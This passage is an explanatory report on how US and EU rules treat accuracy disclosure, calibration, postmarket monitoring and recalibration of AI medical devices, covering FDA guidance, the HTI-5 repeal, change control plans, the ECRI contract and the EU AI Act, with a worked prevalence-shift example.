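FDA could ask for more in a particular case. It treats missing or misunderstood information as a risk that makers should assess and can control through the design of the screen. If clinicians needed a probability to use a device safely, a reviewer would have grounds to ask for one. But the draft contains no general recommendation to display a confidence value.

### The health-record rule and its repeal

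Much of the predictive software in hospitals is not legally a medical device. Congress excluded some decision-support software for health professionals from that category. To qualify, the software must meet several conditions, including that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. FDA does not require a submission or a label from the maker of an excluded tool.

A rule on health-record software filled part of this gap. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a voluntary certification programme for such software, and hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. ONC's HTI-1 rule (Federal Register, 2024) required developers of certified software to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied, such as a sepsis alert. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*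 (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), an article on a medical AI blog, lists some of them: who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was for, what data it learned from, how well it performed and how the developer would monitor it. Developers also had to manage each tool's risks.

HTI-1 was broader than Part 801 but still left gaps on uncertainty. Developers had to report measures of validity but could choose which statistics to use. They could also mark some items as unavailable, including the results of outside tests and performance on a hospital's own data. A hospital would most want to see these two items before relying on a tool.

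These duties end on 28 December 2026. In December 2025, ONC proposed to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven, including the one on decision support, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). ONC issued its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, in October 2026. The rule removes only 14 criteria, but it still drops the source attributes and the risk-management duty, as proposed.

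ONC's main reason was that clinicians rarely opened the information while caring for patients. It also argued that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for FDA and a federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of commenters opposed the change. Some replied that the real readers were the hospital staff who buy software and check its safety.

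That reply is persuasive, because how often clinicians open a document is poor evidence of its value to a purchasing committee. The appeal to FDA is also weak, at least for software outside FDA's authority. A hospital can still demand the same information in its contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, though a small hospital may have little bargaining power. Hospitals should also ask for the share of positive cases in the training data, which they need for the prevalence correction.

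### What European instructions must contain

The EU Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, binds manufacturers directly and refers to accuracy more explicitly than Part 801 does. Under Annex I, makers of diagnostic devices and devices with a measuring function must state the limits of the devices' accuracy. The instructions for use must describe the device's performance characteristics, intended purpose, intended patients and any remaining risks.

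These requirements cover thermometers as well as software, and they do not specify how a maker should express the limits of accuracy. For a thermometer, "within 0.1°C" is enough, but the maker of a cancer classifier might give sensitivity and specificity with or without confidence intervals, from one hospital or from ten. The Regulation does not specifically require results by subgroup or a measure of calibration, and it does not require the device to show its confidence in each result. A clinic can learn from the instructions whether the device is meant for adults with chest pain, for example, but perhaps not how common the disease was among the adults it was tested on. The EU AI Act adds its own requirements for the instructions that accompany high-risk systems.

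On paper, European manufacturers have a firmer duty to disclose accuracy, but the FDA's draft describes good disclosure much more clearly.

### What makers have published

Audits of FDA's public summaries suggest that makers disclose far less than the draft recommends. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined 130 devices that FDA authorised between 2015 and 2020. The public documents did not give the test sample size for 59 of them. The median for the other 71 was 300 patients or cases. The documents for 93 devices did not report evaluation at more than one site, and those for only 17 of the 130 mentioned that the maker had considered performance in demographic subgroups.

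More recent audits found similar gaps. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) looked at 903 devices and found reports of clinical performance studies for 505. Of those, 29% had data by sex and 23% addressed age groups. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) covered 1,012 devices and found no performance measure in more than half of the summaries, so fewer than half could have included a confidence interval for one.

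These audits cover only what was published, and FDA may have seen much more. Makers can leave trade secrets out of a summary, and some of the devices came to market long before FDA wrote its draft. But a hospital has only what the maker publishes or agrees to share. With a median sample of 300, the confidence intervals would often be wide. For example, if 60 of 300 patients had the disease and a device caught 51 of them, its sensitivity would be 85%, with an interval from about 74% to 92%.

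### Does a displayed confidence value help clinicians?

Showing output confidence lets a clinician treat a borderline result differently from a clear one. For example, a doctor might order another test at 52% confidence but begin treatment at 97%.

FDA cites research on transparency in general, reporting that appropriate information has more than doubled people's willingness to use a device and that model cards, which are short standard summaries of a model, can increase trust and understanding. But willingness and trust are poor measures of benefit here, since people may also trust a device that reports high confidence in wrong answers. FDA also cautions that badly designed explanations and visual aids can mislead users, and wants makers to test them.

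Experiments that measured decisions have had mixed results. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues asked 302 clinicians to diagnose images of skin lesions, with and without help from AI. When the clinicians saw the AI's probability for each of seven possible diagnoses, their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. Seeing only the probability that the lesion was malignant did not improve their accuracy. Because the study compared AI help with no AI help, the gain may have come more from seeing which diagnosis the AI rated most likely than from the probabilities. When the researchers made the AI's advice wrong, it misled clinicians at every level of experience, including experts.

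In *Effect of confidence and explanation on accuracy and trust calibration in AI-assisted decision making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) came closer to isolating the effect of confidence. Members of the public predicted people's incomes with help from a model. Those who saw the model's confidence relied on the model more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, as advocates of such displays hope, but their decisions were no more accurate overall. The researchers suggest that people can correct the model when its confidence is low only if they also have information it lacks. Doctors may be better placed to do so because they can examine the patient and order more tests, but the experiment did not test this.

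The benefit also depends on calibration. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Li, Yang and colleagues found that people relied too much on an overconfident system and too little on an underconfident one. Information that helped participants recognise the miscalibration reduced overreliance but also made them distrust the system and neglect useful advice.

A duty to display confidence would therefore do little good without a duty to check calibration where people use the device. In the screening programme described earlier, a doctor would see a 50% risk for a patient whose true risk was about 7.5%. The doctor might well order an invasive test that would have seemed unjustified if the device had shown only a "suspicious" label.

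## Who monitors a medical device, and when may it be recalibrated?

In the United States, no general rule requires anyone to check an AI device's calibration at each hospital that uses it. Manufacturers must monitor for defects and harm across all their customers. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but FDA does not require them to measure the device's accuracy. A device could therefore give badly calibrated risk estimates at one hospital for years while both the manufacturer and the hospital complied with these rules.

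### What makers must monitor

Makers' duties come from regulations that cover all kinds of devices. Part 820 of Title 21 requires each maker to run a quality system, a set of documented procedures for designing a device, handling complaints and correcting faults. Part 803 requires makers to tell FDA about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, and Part 806 requires them to report corrections they make to reduce a risk to health.

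In its January 2025 draft guidance, FDA says makers should have a plan for monitoring an AI device's performance after it goes on sale. Whether a maker has to submit that plan depends on the device's regulatory pathway.

| Route | Which devices use it | Monitoring plan |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Those substantially equivalent to a device already on the market | Generally not required, unless it is a special control for that type of device |
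| De Novo request | New types with low or moderate risk and no equivalent on the market | FDA may make it a special control for the type |
| Premarket approval (PMA) | Mostly high-risk devices, whose makers must demonstrate safety and effectiveness directly | FDA may make it a condition of approval |

Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, so their makers can usually reach the market without showing FDA how they will detect drift. FDA also does not usually assess a maker's quality system when it reviews a 510(k). De Novo decisions are few, but the special controls they set also bind later 510(k) devices of the same type.

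FDA suggests that a plan cover changes in performance and their likely causes, including changes in disease prevalence, shifts in the input data, corrupted data and changes in how people use the device. The plan should also describe how the maker will correct problems and tell users about them. FDA recommends no particular statistic, minimum number of patients or interval between checks, so a maker's plan could track only discrimination, which would have missed EuroSCORE's drift.

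Incident reports are a poor substitute for this kind of monitoring. A doctor who sees a healthy patient with a displayed risk of 20% has no reason to report anything, since most such patients should be healthy. Miscalibration shows up only in the combined results of many patients. FDA notes that users are especially likely to miss a decline in performance when a device is part of a highly automated process, or when it makes a prognosis and different staff see the patient later. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) points out that the reporting form has categories only for malfunction, injury and death. The association suggests adding fields for an algorithm's stability and for differences between its training data and the population it serves.

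FDA can also order a maker to collect data on a device already on the market, under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. But Coleman's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025), a paper for the Paragon Health Institute think tank, notes that FDA has called this authority limited and acknowledged that it lacks the resources to expand such surveillance much. FDA's own system for using health records and billing data to find device problems was at an early stage in July 2024, according to *FDA Has Begun Building an Active Postmarket Surveillance System* (2024), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

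### How a change plan works

A maker that finds a problem may need the FDA's permission to fix it. The maker of a 510(k) device must file a new submission before making a major change to the intended use or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The maker of a high-risk device needs a supplement to its approval for changes that affect safety or effectiveness.

Section 515C, which Congress added to the Act in December 2022, lets a maker ask FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) along with the device. Later changes that are consistent with the plan need no new submission. FDA may require the plan to include labelling, performance requirements and a duty to notify if the device does not work as intended under the plan. The law applies to all devices, but FDA's final, non-binding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined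 Change Control Plan* (August 2025), concerns those with AI.

The first part of a plan, the description of modifications, lists a limited number of specific changes, the performance the maker expects from each and how often the maker will make them. It also states whether the changes will be automatic or manual. The maker must state whether each change is global (the same for every device on the market) or local (different between sites or patients). For a local change, the maker describes the site conditions that would justify it. Local changes are more useful for recalibration because a correction that suits one hospital may make the device perform worse at another.

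The modification protocol then explains how the maker will carry out each change. It covers four things:

- how the maker will collect data and keep test data separate from the data it uses to adjust the model
- how it will retrain the model, and what will trigger retraining, such as drift or a certain amount of new data
- how it will test the result, with the criteria for success fixed in advance
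- how it will install the update, inform users and monitor the device afterwards

The maker compares each new version with both the original and the most recent one. If a change fails its test and the maker cannot trace the failure to something outside the plan, it must record the failure and leave the change out.

The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. The combined assessment matters when a maker may adjust a device many times, because small changes could each pass a test and still add up to a device that behaves quite differently from the one FDA reviewed.

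FDA recommends that makers state on the label that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised predetermined change control plan (PCCP), so users know that an update may change its performance. After an update, the maker should explain what it changed, which data it used and how the device now performs. The label should also describe changes specific to the user's site. A hospital is therefore more likely to learn that its device has been changed under a PCCP than that its device needs a change.

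Several changes still need a new submission. A plan cannot take a device outside its intended use, and FDA thinks it would be difficult to judge in advance most changes to the indications for use, which specify the condition a device addresses and the patients it is for. FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025) notes some "wiggle room" for certain changes to the indications, but FDA decides case by case. Changing the plan itself also generally needs FDA's review. If a maker departs from its plan, the device generally counts as adulterated and misbranded, and FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

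In FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the December 2024 version of the guidance, agency staff stressed that plans are optional. A maker that has a plan does not have to use it, because FDA does not treat skipping a planned change as a departure from the plan. Section 515C therefore makes recalibration easier but does not require it.

### One hospital, with and without a plan

Suppose FDA has cleared a device that displays each patient's risk of a disease and flags anyone at 20% or more. The maker developed it in hospitals where 20% of patients had the disease, and there it was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.85. Another hospital now uses it for the same purpose, but only 5% of its patients have the disease. Assume that nothing else differs and that the device's scores, on the log odds scale, follow bell curves of equal width in sick and healthy patients.

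The hospital can spot the problem quickly if it follows up its patients. The displayed risks for the first 200 patients add up to about 31 expected cases, but only about ten patients turn out to have the disease. The prevalence correction multiplies each patient's odds by about 0.21, which is the same as lowering the intercept by 1.56. It changes a displayed risk of 20% to about 5%.

To make the device flag only patients whose true risk is 20% or more, the maker can lower the intercept and keep the threshold at 20%. Leaving the displayed risks as they are and raising the threshold to 54% would flag the same patients.

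| Per 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the disease | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 258 | 53 |
| Flagged patients with the disease | 38 | 19 |
| False alarms | 220 | 34 |
| Sensitivity | 77% | 37% |
| Specificity | 77% | 96% |

The correction works as intended, since every patient it stops flagging has a true risk below 20%. But it also halves the device's sensitivity, one of the main figures FDA reviewed.

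Without a PCCP, the maker has to decide whether this change needs a new 510(k). FDA's guidance on software changes generally exempts a fix made solely to return a device to its cleared specification. The maker could argue that a new intercept does this if the specification requires accurate probabilities, but if it requires a sensitivity of at least 75%, the same correction moves the device further from it. With sensitivity falling this far, a cautious maker would file. FDA aims to decide within 90 days of its own review time, on top of the time the maker needs to gather evidence, and the result would help only this hospital. A maker with hundreds of customers is unlikely to do this for each of them.

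In the meantime, the hospital could tell its doctors to act only on displayed risks of 54% or more. This would change the hospital's policy, not the device. The hospital could not respond to miscalibration this way if the device showed only "suspicious" or "not suspicious" instead of a probability.

With a PCCP, the maker would have settled most of these questions before selling the device. The plan might let the maker adjust the intercept locally by up to 2 in either direction, at most once a year, wherever the number of cases differs from the predicted number by more than a quarter. The protocol might require 100 confirmed cases to calculate the new intercept and another 100 to test it. The maker would then install the new intercept without a new submission, document the change and tell the hospital how the device now performs there.

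If the plan required a sensitivity of at least 75% at every site, the correction would fail and the maker would have to leave the device miscalibrated. To avoid this, the maker would need to define success by calibration and persuade FDA in the impact assessment that finding 19 cases per 1,000 patients instead of 38 is acceptable in return for 186 fewer false alarms. FDA might reasonably refuse if missing a case is very dangerous, but then the 20% threshold was probably too high to begin with.

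The data requirement would cause a delay. If the hospital used the device on 2,000 patients a year, it would take a year to find the first 100 cases and another year to find the second 100. Separate test data are essential when a maker retrains a large model, because the model can fit the noise in its training data. Fitting a single new intercept carries much less of that risk, so a maker could reasonably propose a smaller test.

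At a hospital with 2% prevalence, the intercept correction would be about −2.5, which is outside the plan's limit and probably needs a new submission. Using a device cleared for patients with symptoms to screen healthy people would probably fall outside its intended use, and no PCCP could cover it.

### What existing plans cover

FDA names each authorised PCCP in the device's authorisation letter and recommends that the public summary describe the planned changes and how the maker will test them. The agency has said that most of the submissions with PCCPs it has reviewed were for devices that use machine learning. It considers three kinds of change suitable in principle. A maker may improve a device's performance by retraining it on new data of the same type, make it work with new equipment such as another brand of scanner, or adapt it to a specific group within the population it already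 serves. A local intercept would fit best under the first or third kind, but the guidance concentrates on retraining, and makers would have to work out the details of a recalibration plan with FDA reviewers.

### Rules outside the United States

The EU Medical Device Regulation gives makers a firmer duty to monitor their devices. They must actively and systematically collect data on a device's performance throughout its life, under a plan that sets indicators and threshold values for reassessing its benefits and risks. Most diagnostic software falls into class IIa or higher, so its makers must also write periodic safety reports, at least every two years for class IIa and every year for the higher classes. The Regulation does not specify calibration as an indicator, so a maker can still choose measures that would miss a prevalence shift.

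Makers must tell a notified body, a company that a government has designated to assess devices, about planned substantial changes to their quality system or range of devices. For the highest-risk devices, they also need its approval for changes that could affect safety or performance. As adopted in 2017, the Regulation has no equivalent of section 515C. Devices still on sale under certificates from the older EU directives also lose their transitional status if their design or intended purpose changes significantly. A maker may therefore prefer not to recalibrate a miscalibrated device. The EU AI Act adds its own rules on changes planned in advance.

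Great Britain strengthened its monitoring rules in June 2025 and now requires manufacturers to have a surveillance plan for each device. Canada and Japan handle changes more like the United States does. Health Canada accepts PCCPs for machine-learning devices, and in 2023 it published joint principles for these plans with the FDA and the British regulator. Since 2020, Japanese law has allowed manufacturers to get a plan for future improvements confirmed in advance, then notify the regulator of each change instead of seeking a new approval.

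### Who checks in practice

Many American hospitals do not test these tools locally, since they have no duty to. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated the models' accuracy on their own data, and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with more money and technical expertise were more likely to run these checks. The survey covered all predictive models, not only medical devices, and an evaluation could have been a single check at installation.

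More recent figures suggest that the use of AI has grown faster than the capacity to test it. In a survey described in *CCM and KLAS Research Report* (Pennic, 2026), 93% of health systems had deployed AI, but fewer than half had a dedicated data environment for testing it. Hospitals can rarely rely on trial results either. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that researchers could link only 34 of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices to registered prospective trials, and that only three had been evaluated for outcomes such as death or readmission.

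*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices that FDA had authorised by November 2024 and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. In FDA's terms, a recall can be a software correction that leaves the device in use. The low share of recalled devices, about 6%, is weak evidence that the rest work well, because a recall requires someone to detect a problem and trace it to the device. Gradual miscalibration at one hospital is unlikely to be detected or traced.

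### The ECRI contract

FDA is now paying for more systematic monitoring. On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates medical technology, announced that it had won an FDA contract to monitor the real-world performance of AI devices. Two weeks earlier, its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had said that ECRI was looking for hospitals to help it develop a way of measuring performance over time, but he gave no timetable or contract value (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026).

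According to Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, ECRI will form an advisory group of hospitals, recruit members until March 2027, analyse 12 months of data and publish its findings in reports and interactive dashboards. Yesil calls this a nationwide, real-time system, which goes further than Schabacker's description of a framework still in development. Useful results are unlikely before 2028 if the 12 months begin after recruitment closes.

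The project could fill a gap, because comparing hospitals can show whether a fault lies in the device or in local conditions. How much it shows about calibration will depend on whether ECRI collects the predicted probabilities along with confirmed outcomes, and on which hospitals join. Hospitals with good data and spare staff are the most likely to volunteer, and they probably have the fewest undetected problems.

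ECRI has also extended its long-running problem-reporting network to AI. In its survey, published with the announcement, 9% of respondents said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Respondents most often encountered programs that write up notes from consultations. Many of these programs are not medical devices, so the figure cannot be used as an error rate for devices.

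Schabacker also asked who in a hospital has the authority to act. Someone must be able to override a device immediately, suspend it across a unit and decide when it is safe to use again. FDA's guidance on PCCPs covers the manufacturer's role in such decisions in detail, but a hospital has to make its own arrangements.

### Can small hospitals afford to monitor?

Hospitals object that they lack the staff and data systems for this work. The American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other organisations, asked FDA to address these barriers and to concentrate on higher-risk devices, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight*. The association also suggested that FDA require makers to do more monitoring, from periodic tests to continuous surveillance, depending on the device.

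RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that industry groups and Olympus, which makes endoscopes, told the same FDA consultation that makers already do enough and that FDA should rely on existing quality-system rules. Those rules require makers to collect feedback and act on complaints, but a maker cannot calculate calibration from complaints. It needs patient outcomes, which are in hospitals' records. A duty on makers alone would therefore achieve little unless hospitals had a reason to share their data, and even then hospitals would have to do some of the work.

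The cost also depends on whether a hospital wants to detect an error or correct it. In the example above, 200 patients were enough to detect a large error but not to correct it. With ten cases among 200 patients, the true prevalence could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4% to 9%, so a displayed risk of 50% might really mean a risk as low as 9% or as high as 28%. A small hospital could run the cheap check for large errors itself and ask the maker to investigate when the device fails. The maker could then pool data from similar hospitals to work out the correction. This arrangement would answer much of the objection about cost, although a small hospital would still miss modest errors, and even the cheap check would not work for rare diseases.

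Software may reduce the work further. Healthcare IT News' *HHS to fund AI-enabled medical device maintenance tools* describes PRECISE-AI, a federal programme to develop tools that monitor clinical AI and help maintain its performance. FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* explains that the agency's researchers are working on ways to detect changes in a device's inputs. Input checks can run without anyone confirming diagnoses. They could detect a new scanner or an older group of patients, and often a change in prevalence, since a hospital with fewer sick patients will usually have different test results overall. But concept shift can leave the inputs unchanged, so detecting it still requires someone to establish which patients had the disease.

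## What does the EU AI Act require?

The EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to declare the systems' accuracy, monitor them for as long as they are in use and act when a system no longer complies. Organisations that use the systems must also monitor them, which no general US rule requires of hospitals. But the requirements for high-risk systems do not mention confidence intervals, calibration or the confidence of a single output, and will not apply before December 2027.

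Under the Act, the provider is whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market under their own name, and the deployer is whoever uses it under their own authority. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool is a deployer, while a bank that builds its own credit model is both provider and deployer.

A system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as judging people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and triaging emergency patients. Annex I lists EU product laws, including the Medical Device Regulation. If a product covered by one of these laws needs an outside assessment, AI that is the product or a safety component of it is high-risk. For medical software, this generally means class IIa or higher.

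### When the duties start

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to change when its duties apply, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment was published on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

| Date | What happens |
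|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the Act with product laws |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission rules limiting requirements that product laws already cover |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for Annex III uses, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices |
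| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

Sources disagree about when incident reporting starts. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* dates it from 2 August 2026, because the amendment postponed only part of Chapter III and incident reporting is in Chapter IX. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the two later dates, December 2027 and August 2028. The bank's reading makes more sense, since the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, and until they apply there are no high-risk systems to report on.

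### What providers must disclose

The European Commission publishes the Act article by article on its AI Act Service Desk website. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the accuracy levels, and the metrics behind them, in the instructions for use. Article 13 adds to what those instructions must contain:

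- the accuracy that users can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may change it
- how the system performs for particular groups of people, when appropriate
- relevant information about the training and test data, when appropriate
- information that helps deployers interpret the output, where applicable
- any changes to the system and its performance that the provider planned at the initial assessment
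- maintenance measures, including how often they are needed

The AI Act's disclosure requirements are more specific than the Medical Device Regulation's. For example, a change in prevalence is a foreseeable circumstance that can lower a test's positive predictive value, so a provider that declares this value should warn users about it. A hospital could also argue that the provider should disclose the share of positive cases in the training data, but the Act requires such information only "when appropriate", which gives the provider room to refuse.

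The list does not include performance uncertainty. Two providers could both declare a sensitivity of 85%, even if one tested its device on 60 patients with the disease and the other on 6,000. The figure from the smaller test would be far less certain. Recital 74 urges providers to avoid misleading statements, and a bare figure from a very small test is arguably misleading, but recitals explain a law's purpose and do not create duties.

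The Act also does not require a system to show its confidence in each result. Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A regulator could argue that doctors need a probability to do this, but a provider could reply that a "suspicious" label with clear instructions is enough.

Calibration is the hardest case because the provider chooses the metrics. For example, the maker of the device described earlier developed it in hospitals where 20% of patients had the disease, but another hospital uses it where only 5% do.

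| Possible metric | Original hospitals | New hospital | New hospital after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Sensitivity | 77% | 77% | 37% |
| Specificity | 77% | 77% | 96% |
| Share of flagged patients with the disease | 45% | 15% | 36% |
| Predicted cases per actual case | 1 | about 3 | 1 |

If the provider declares only the metrics in the top three rows, the device counts as performing consistently at the new hospital, even though it predicts three times too many cases. Recalibrating it would then appear to make it worse, because sensitivity would fall to half the declared level. If the provider declares calibration, the device falls short of its declared performance until it is recalibrated.

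The Act defines "performance" as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If a device's purpose is to tell doctors how likely a disease is, it fails at that purpose when it gives the wrong probabilities, whatever metrics are in its instructions. Annex IV also requires the provider to explain in its technical documentation why its metrics suit the system. An assessor could therefore ask why a tool that displays probabilities has no measure of calibration. This reading of the Act seems the better one, but no provider can yet be sure that the authorities will adopt it.

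### What standards could add

Harmonised standards are meant to settle details of this kind. Once the EU has published a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are drafting standards for the Act on subjects including accuracy and robustness.

The draft standards give no such presumption and can still change, so they don't yet add to what providers must declare. Even the final standards will be voluntary, because providers can show compliance in other ways, but most will probably follow them to reduce their legal risk. If the final standards required a confidence interval around each accuracy figure, and a calibration curve for any system that outputs probabilities, they would fill most of the gap without a change in the law.

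### Data from the right setting

Article 10 addresses distribution shift before a system reaches the market. Training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, with appropriate statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. The data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used, to the extent that its intended purpose requires. Article 42 presumes that a provider has met this last requirement if it has trained and tested its system on data from that setting.

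The provider writes the intended purpose, so it largely controls how much data it needs. A device for "adults with chest pain in European emergency departments" needs data from a wide range of hospitals. A device for specialist heart clinics needs less, but a community hospital that uses it will be using it outside its intended purpose.

Representative data do not guarantee calibration at any particular site. Suppose a maker trains a model on equal numbers of patients from two hospitals, one with 20% prevalence and the other with 5%, and the model is well calibrated across the two combined. If its inputs do not indicate which hospital a patient comes from, and the hospitals differ only in prevalence, a displayed risk of 20% corresponds to an actual risk of about 30% in the first hospital and about 8% in the second. Article 10 can keep the training data from being wholly unlike the patients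 a model is used on, but local differences like these have to be found after installation.

The 2026 amendment makes it easier to look for such differences between groups of patients or borrowers. Checking calibration by ethnicity, for instance, requires sensitive personal data. A new Article 4a allows deployers of high-risk systems to process these data, subject to safeguards, where strictly necessary to detect and correct serious bias, but it does not oblige them to look for bias.

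### Monitoring by the provider and the deployer

Under Article 72, providers must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use them to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Their monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. Like device law, Article 72 does not require a particular statistic, sample size or interval between checks.

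The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans. The amendment replaced this with guidance and a template that the European Parliament and Council describe as voluntary, so that providers can fit monitoring to their own organisations. The guidance can recommend that every provider of a risk score track calibration, but it can't require this, as a binding template could have. It is due three months before the first duties apply, and many providers will have designed their monitoring by then.

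Providers depend on deployers for outcome data, but Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide. Under Article 26, deployers must monitor a system on the basis of its instructions and inform the provider where relevant. The instructions therefore determine how much monitoring a deployer such as a hospital has to do. They could require it to compare predicted and actual cases every quarter, but if they only require staff to watch for malfunctions, the hospital can probably comply without looking at outcomes. A provider that wants to sell to busy hospitals has some incentive to require little monitoring.

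Deployers must also keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's intended purpose calls for it. A bank whose credit model predicts default within a year should keep them for longer than six months, because otherwise it would delete the predictions before it knew which borrowers had defaulted. The Act leaves the bank to work this out.

Article 26 also requires deployers that control the input data to ensure that the data are sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. This is difficult to apply to a hospital, which can make sure that staff enter blood pressure correctly but cannot choose patients who resemble those in the provider's test. The duty makes more sense as a reason not to use a system on people it was not meant for.

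### What happens when something goes wrong

A deployer that has reason to think a system may present a risk even when people use it as instructed must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use of the system. Here, risk means a potential for harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable given the intended purpose. A device that displays a 20% chance of disease when the true figure is 5% could meet this test if the error led to many needless biopsies, but probably not if it led only to an extra blood test.

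Under Article 20, a provider with reason to believe that its system does not comply with the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. Recalibration would be one way to correct a system, and Article 20 is the closest the Act comes to requiring it. But the duty applies to miscalibration only if miscalibration counts as non-compliance, which depends on the choice of metrics.

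Article 73 requires a provider to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died and 2 days if the incident is widespread or seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. For medical devices, the AI Act requires reports only for breaches of fundamental rights laws, because device law already has a system for reporting deaths and injuries.

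The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as an early warning system that lets authorities identify harmful patterns. Reporting is unlikely to provide early warning of miscalibration, which is rarely visible in a single incident. A credit model that overstated default risk for one ethnic group might be an exception, if the result was unlawful discrimination.

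### Is a local recalibration a substantial modification?

Suppose the maker wants to correct the device at the hospital with 5% prevalence by lowering its intercept. If this change counts as a substantial modification, Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. This applies even if the system stays with its current deployer, so the maker is not exempt because the change affects only one hospital.

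A change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the intended purpose. A new intercept for the same kind of patient does not alter the intended purpose, so it is a substantial modification only if it affects compliance and the provider did not foresee or plan it.

"Affected" could mean changed in any way or changed for the worse. The correction makes the displayed risks accurate, which arguably improves compliance, but it also halves sensitivity. If the instructions declare a sensitivity of 77%, the device no longer matches them, and a cautious maker would treat the correction as a substantial modification. If the maker had instead declared the device's calibration and explained that sensitivity would vary with prevalence, it would have a good case that the correction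 is not a substantial modification.

Planning the change in advance should avoid the problem, much as a PCCP does in the United States. But Article 43 exempts planned changes in systems that "continue to learn" after they reach the market, which a recital describes as systems that adapt automatically. The maker's device does not learn, since an engineer calculates and installs the new intercept.

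On a narrow reading, then, the exemption does not cover this device. This reading is supported by the fact that the exemption would be redundant if the definition of substantial modification already excluded every planned change. On a broader reading, the definition does exclude every planned change, because it covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan, whether or not the system learns. Article 13 likewise requires every provider to disclose planned changes. The narrow reading would also, oddly, require a new assessment for a system that an engineer had altered and tested but not for one that had altered itself. The broader reading is more convincing, but it needs confirmation.

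In its answers to common questions, the European Commission advises providers of high-risk systems to anticipate how a system will evolve and to address this in their risk management, but does not resolve the point. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, published by the European Office of Cyprus, lists guidelines on substantial modification that the Commission planned for 2026. In June 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a report by the think tank CERRE, described them as still in development.

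### When the hospital makes the change

A hospital with its own statisticians might prefer to do its own recalibration. But under Article 25, a deployer that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider. It must then assess the system's conformity, write the technical documentation and run a quality management system, which few hospitals could do just to adjust one intercept.

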